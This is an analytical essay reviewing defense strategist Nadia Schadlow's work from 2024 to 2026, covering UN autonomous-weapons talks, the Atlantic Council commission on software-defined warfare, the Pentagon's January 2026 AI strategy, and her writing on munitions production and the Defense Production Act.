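A decision in Geneva on November 21, 2026, two years after Schadlow wrote the report, is a useful case for judging her view of treaties, although the comparison is not hers. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified, agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The agreement leaves open whether any rules will be binding.

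The talks fit her complaint about large multilateral processes. They have gone on for more than a decade, and the convention works by consensus, so one country can block the rest. Brazil's ambassador, who wanted negotiations on a rulebook, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

But the United States was one of the countries holding the talks back, along with Russia, which Schadlow calls a revisionist power. The consensus rule slows the forum, but it also lets the United States block any convention proposed there.

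Supporters of binding rules could form a coalition of the willing too, and write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did with the 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines. The treaty would not bind the countries that stayed out, including some of the biggest arms producers, but it could make it harder for American allies that signed it to fight alongside American autonomous weapons. Schadlow already worries about whether allied forces can work together. Belgium, a NATO member, was among the seven countries that proposed the negotiations.

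## Pentagon software, AI adoption and defense production, 2024–2026

No signed article by Schadlow devoted to AI has surfaced from the two years after the 2024 report. One may well exist, since the Hudson Institute told its supporters that major publications featured her regularly in 2025. The closest thing to a new statement is *America's AI Blind Spots*, a public conversation she held in May 2026 at the AI+ Expo of the Special Competitive Studies Project, where she is on the advisory board. In *The Countdown is On* (2026), the project's president, Ylli Bajraktari, gave the main exhibition's dates as May 7–9.

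Hudson lists three topics for the conversation but does not quote Schadlow. The 2024 report had already covered two of them, technology adoption and infrastructure. The third is cognitive warfare, or attempts to influence what an adversary's people believe and how they make decisions, which is similar to the propaganda discussed in the 2017 strategy. The title implies that Americans are missing something about AI, but organizers often choose such titles, and we can only guess what she had in mind.

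In early 2026 she wrote about international order instead. *The Globalist Delusion*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in February, contrasts two "operating systems", one built on global institutions and the other on nation-states. *The Limits of Global Governance*, a March essay for Engelsberg Ideas that does not mention AI, returns to this contrast. Her main example is Iran, where she says years of agreements and inspections failed to stop the nuclear program and states were needed to mobilize forces. Iran is weaker evidence than she suggests. By most accounts it kept to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal until after the United States withdrew in 2018, so the deal's failure may show only that an agreement suffers when its strongest party leaves.

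The March essay, however, clarifies her position on treaties. She grants that multilateral institutions are good at bringing parties together, sharing information and coordinating. Horowitz's proposed agreement on incidents with autonomous weapons would need little more than that, but limits on AI development would need inspection and enforcement, where she trusts global bodies least.

### The Commission on Software-Defined Warfare

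Schadlow also served on a commission on software-defined warfare set up by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Software-defined warfare means building military power around software that can be updated quickly instead of hardware that changes slowly. The 17 commissioners included Mark Esper, a defense secretary in Trump's first term, and Jack Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin (2025) wrote the commission's final report on Pentagon software, *Atlantic Council Commission on Software-Defined Warfare*, released on March 27.

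Her membership shows that she was willing to stand behind the report's general direction, which fits her own complaints about slow government and legacy systems. She may not have written any of it or agreed with every item, since commission members often accept proposals they would have worded differently or left out.

Another 21 commissioners came from industry. They included the chief executive of Lockheed Martin and executives from Scale AI, Primer AI and Helsing, all of which sell software or AI to armed forces. They know how hard it is to sell to the Pentagon, but they also stand to gain if it buys more commercial software, as the commission recommends.

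McNamara and colleagues start from the same view of geopolitics as Schadlow, and add that US defense budgets are flat after inflation and that American factories could not meet the demands of a major war. Rebuilding industry will take years, and they present software as something the Pentagon can improve sooner to fill gaps in the meantime.

They argue that the Pentagon still buys software through procedures designed for hardware. A ship's design can stay much the same for decades, but a drone's navigation software may need changes within weeks if an enemy learns to jam it. The Pentagon has no department-wide way to deliver such updates as quickly as threats change. Its offices build systems separately, and those systems then fail to connect on the battlefield. Soldiers have few places to try out new software, and companies cannot easily tell what the Pentagon wants or when it will buy.

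The authors announce ten recommendations but list nine. They say the Pentagon should organize its data and pay for shared AI tools, make its systems work together, modernize testing, and buy commercial software by default. They say it should also change how it writes software requirements, remove restrictions on software funding, find better measures of progress, help software talent across the department, and finish building a corps of specialists.

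The recommendation on connecting systems addresses a concern similar to Schadlow's about allies' "digital fires". It proposes building systems from modules with standard interfaces, so that a new sensor can pass data to an old command system without a custom link. It also proposes sharing the technical plans with allies "when feasible", but an ally that gets them late may already have bought an incompatible system.

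### Data, AI tools and the 101st Airborne

The first recommendation relies on the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central office for data and AI. The commission wanted the CDAO to acquire common platforms for building and running AI models, along with reusable datasets ready for training. Each service would appoint a liaison to find out what the office already had, so the services did not pay for the same thing several times. The services would buy the specialized tools the CDAO was unlikely to provide. Companies could use classified and unclassified datasets to show that their products work on military problems.

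To show how this would work, McNamara and colleagues imagine the Army's 101st Airborne Division deciding it could use automatic target recognition, software that identifies things like tanks in images. The division's leaders first ask the CDAO and the Army's chief information officer what tools already exist. The division's experts then work on the parts only they know well, such as which targets matter and where the software's output should enter their decisions. Once they have a minimum viable product, the simplest version that is useful, senior leaders plan how to add it to the Army's next command-and-control system.

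Under this arrangement, the center provides the tools and each unit decides what to do with them. This is sensible because a division knows its mission but has no reason to be good at storing data or running models, while a central office has the opposite strengths. It is also a better answer than Schadlow gave in 2024 to the question of what to decentralize.

The example doesn't address the hardest question, how good the software must be before anyone relies on it. Suppose it examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are enemy tanks. It finds 95 of the tanks and wrongly flags one percent of the other 9,900 vehicles. That produces 99 false alarms and 95 correct alerts, so more than half of the alerts are wrong. An officer who has heard only that the software catches 95 percent of tanks may trust alerts that a better-informed officer would check.

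Sharing also spreads mistakes. If ten divisions build on the same dataset, and it contains few pictures of tanks in snow, all ten may miss tanks in winter. Correcting the dataset would also help all ten, and it is easier than repairing ten separate systems. Sharing is probably still better, provided that someone looks for such gaps and has the authority to make everyone install the correction.

The commission gave the CDAO less authority than its heading, "Mandate enterprise data", implies. The office was to track how well the Pentagon adopted good data practices and recommend actions to the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A military service could keep its data to itself unless one of those officials intervened.

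### Testing and commercial software

The commission's testing proposals would supply some of what the target recognition example lacks. McNamara and colleagues want the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center, which oversees its test facilities, to build digital proving grounds that many offices can use. Normally, developers test whether a system meets its specifications, and a later operational test shows whether soldiers can use it in realistic conditions. Under the proposals, joint teams would share data and tools across both stages and keep testing as the software changes. Continued testing suits AI well because an update can fix one weakness and introduce another.

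In their example, the center builds a facility to test whether drone swarms can overwhelm an enemy's defenses. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, uses the facility to compare companies' products quickly. Early tests might also reveal hostile code hidden in a commercial component.

The more debatable proposal would let experienced companies certify some of their own products. The center would help set the thresholds, and the companies would use their own test equipment. This would relieve a bottleneck, since government testers cannot examine every update from every supplier. But a company eager to ship has a reason to choose easy tests, and thresholds cannot cover situations nobody anticipated. Self-certification makes sense for payroll software, but for software that identifies targets, the Pentagon would at least need to repeat some of the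 tests itself, with data the company has not seen.

The authors mostly want officials to follow the law's existing preference for commercial products when they buy software. Program managers would have to show early that they had looked for a commercial product, and would need extra approval to develop their own. The Pentagon would publish its reasons for ordering custom software, and companies could appeal. The case for this is strong where military needs resemble civilian ones, because a private company may already have spent years improving a product for thousands of customers, and the Pentagon could hardly repeat that work at a reasonable price.

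The method is less convincing, because the authors try to speed up procurement by adding checkpoints and justifications. They list a dozen things for officials to do or record in their plans, and appeals could delay the programs that do need custom software. They may be right that nothing milder would change old habits.

The commission also warns the Pentagon against "unrealistic demands for source code" when buying commercial software, although it wants the Pentagon to be able to change suppliers if a product disappoints. Companies have good reasons to protect their code, but a buyer that cannot inspect the code of a target recognition system has to judge the system entirely from the outside, which makes independent testing more important. If the Pentagon followed the commission's advice on commercial software but not on testing, it could understand its own weapons less well than before.

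### The Pentagon's AI office and the January 2026 strategy

In August 2025, five months after the commission reported, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made the CDAO, the office at the center of the commission's plan, report to the under secretary for research and engineering. The office had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary, so the change added a layer between it and the official the commission expected it to advise. The change also moved the office closer to the people who run military research, which could help it get new tools into use.

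On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, as the Trump administration has called the Pentagon since September 2025. Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and started seven pace-setting projects, including work on drone swarms and AI agents. He told the department to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of public release. The services had to give catalogs of their data to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), and a new board could waive internal rules that hindered the effort. He also required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", so that suppliers could not impose narrower limits.

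The order on data is much stronger than the commission's request that the CDAO track and recommend. The 30-day target also favors commercial products more strongly than the commission did. But it leaves testers very little time, and they could probably meet it only with shared, automated test facilities like those McNamara and colleagues wanted the Pentagon to build. Hegseth openly accepted this tradeoff, writing that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment (AI that does not behave quite as its users intend).

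The strategy is Hegseth's, so it is not evidence of Schadlow's opinions. It does address several of her complaints from 2024. It also sets deadlines, which the strategy she drafted in 2017 did not. She left open whether speed should outweigh the risk of unreliable AI.

### Weapons as computers

Schadlow's own writing from these years is about weapons production. In *Exploit America's Commercial Strengths to Mobilize Weapons Production* (early 2025), Clark, Patt and Schadlow argued that the Pentagon had spent close to $30 billion on missiles and munitions in a year and still had depleted stocks. They blamed the practice of designing weapons for peak performance, which leads to custom parts, few suppliers and production lines that cannot speed up in a war.

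They proposed modular weapons that ordinary contract manufacturers could assemble from widely available parts. These firms make other companies' products, such as computers one month and dialysis machines the next, and earn more than $85 billion a year in the United States. A government depot would then add the warhead and the classified software.

The article applies the commission's main idea to missiles, though it never mentions AI. The three describe cruise missiles as "essentially computers with warheads", whose value depends on navigation, flight control and electronic warfare. If the software can change after the missile leaves the factory, the military can respond to a new countermeasure without replacing its stockpile. A missile designed this way could also receive better target recognition software later, although the three do not say so.

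Their best evidence is that the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen without a sophisticated industrial base, have fielded precision weapons built with commercial electronics. This is also a reason to doubt their optimism about American strengths. If a small militia can buy enough digital technology to threaten ships, that technology is no longer a distinctly American advantage, and military advantage may depend on who can build more weapons.

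Commercial parts carry risks that the article does not discuss. Many electronic components come from East Asia, a dependence Schadlow had warned about in her work with Vinci. Parts could also contain hostile code, as in the commission's example of a drone component. A shortage or hidden flaw in a widely used part could affect many kinds of weapons at once.

### Explosives and the Defense Production Act

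Software also cannot replace energetics, the materials in a weapon that burn or explode, to which Schadlow has given a great deal of attention. AI may make the shortage worse. If decision advantage lets a commander find and strike twice as many targets in a day, the army will use up its missiles about twice as fast, and its advantage in processing information will not last long after they run out. Schadlow does not make this connection herself, but it is the most direct link between her work on AI and her work on production.

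*Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, a September 2025 Hudson Institute memo that Schadlow wrote alone, examines one of the government's main tools for expanding production. The act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president put defense orders ahead of civilian ones and help companies expand through loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments. It helped roughly double US aluminum production between 1950 and 1954.

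She thinks the act has since lost its focus. Congress has widened the act's definition of national defense several times, and presidents have used it for ventilators, baby formula and solar panels. Congress put about $952 million into the act's fund in the 2010s and at least $4.4 billion between 2020 and 2025, but nobody has comprehensively assessed what the act did for the defense industry. Agencies have mostly given grants and seldom used loans or purchase commitments. A grant may help one company, but that doesn't show whether the country can now make more of what it needs.

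The memo's executive summary doesn't mention AI, but the Defense Production Act has been applied to it. In October 2023 Biden used the act to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, in an order that Trump revoked in January 2025. Schadlow is interested in using the act to speed up production, but it can also be used to monitor a new technology.

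Schadlow returned to the missing evidence in August 2026, in *Getting Creative About the Munitions Crisis*. She and Gallagher, a former congressman now at Hudson, separately answered a question about how to fix the munitions shortage. Schadlow cited the $192.5 million that the Pentagon had awarded to seven companies in 2024 to make 22 chemicals for defense systems. She asked "What actually got built?" and which projects had delivered the capacity they promised. Only Gallagher brought up autonomous weapons.

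Her questions would also apply to the Pentagon's AI projects. Counting the models the Pentagon has bought or the people who have logged in does little to show whether its decisions have become faster or better. The 2024 report has the same weakness because Schadlow asked for quick adoption without saying how to measure it.

### Events at Hudson

In autumn 2024, the Hudson Institute listed Schadlow as a speaker on defense innovation and, with Palantir's chief technology officer, on ideas for the new national security team. She also moderated a discussion of how allies could combine their defense industries. These events can suggest what she was spending time on, but they are weaker evidence of her views than her articles, because moderating a discussion does not mean taking a position on its subject.

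Schadlow's event most clearly about AI was on November 13, 2025, when she interviewed Anthony Vinci, her former co-author, about his book on AI and espionage. The claims in the Hudson Institute's *The Fourth Intelligence Revolution* (2025) are Vinci's, including that AI and rivalry with China have started a new era in intelligence. In December 2025 she hosted *Crowding in Capital* (2025), a panel on how the Pentagon can use loans and other financial tools to rebuild industry. In February 2026 the Hudson Institute included her in an event on fusion energy.

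Schadlow's events from June to October 2026 were almost all about industry. She interviewed a Pentagon official about bringing more companies into defense work, joined a panel on new manufacturing techniques, and was due to speak on October 27 about rebuilding the supply of explosives, according to the Hudson Institute. The exception was a Czech-American defense forum, where she was a moderator.

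Schadlow was writing about production before 2024. In October 2023, in the first weeks of the war between Israel and Hamas, she called for a different approach to making munitions in an op-ed, and her articles with Vinci about medical supplies and chips are older. The AI section of the 2024 report looks more like a departure from her usual subject than the start of a new one. Her talk in May 2026 suggests that she kept an interest in AI, but most of her documented work since the report has been about whether the United States can build enough weapons.
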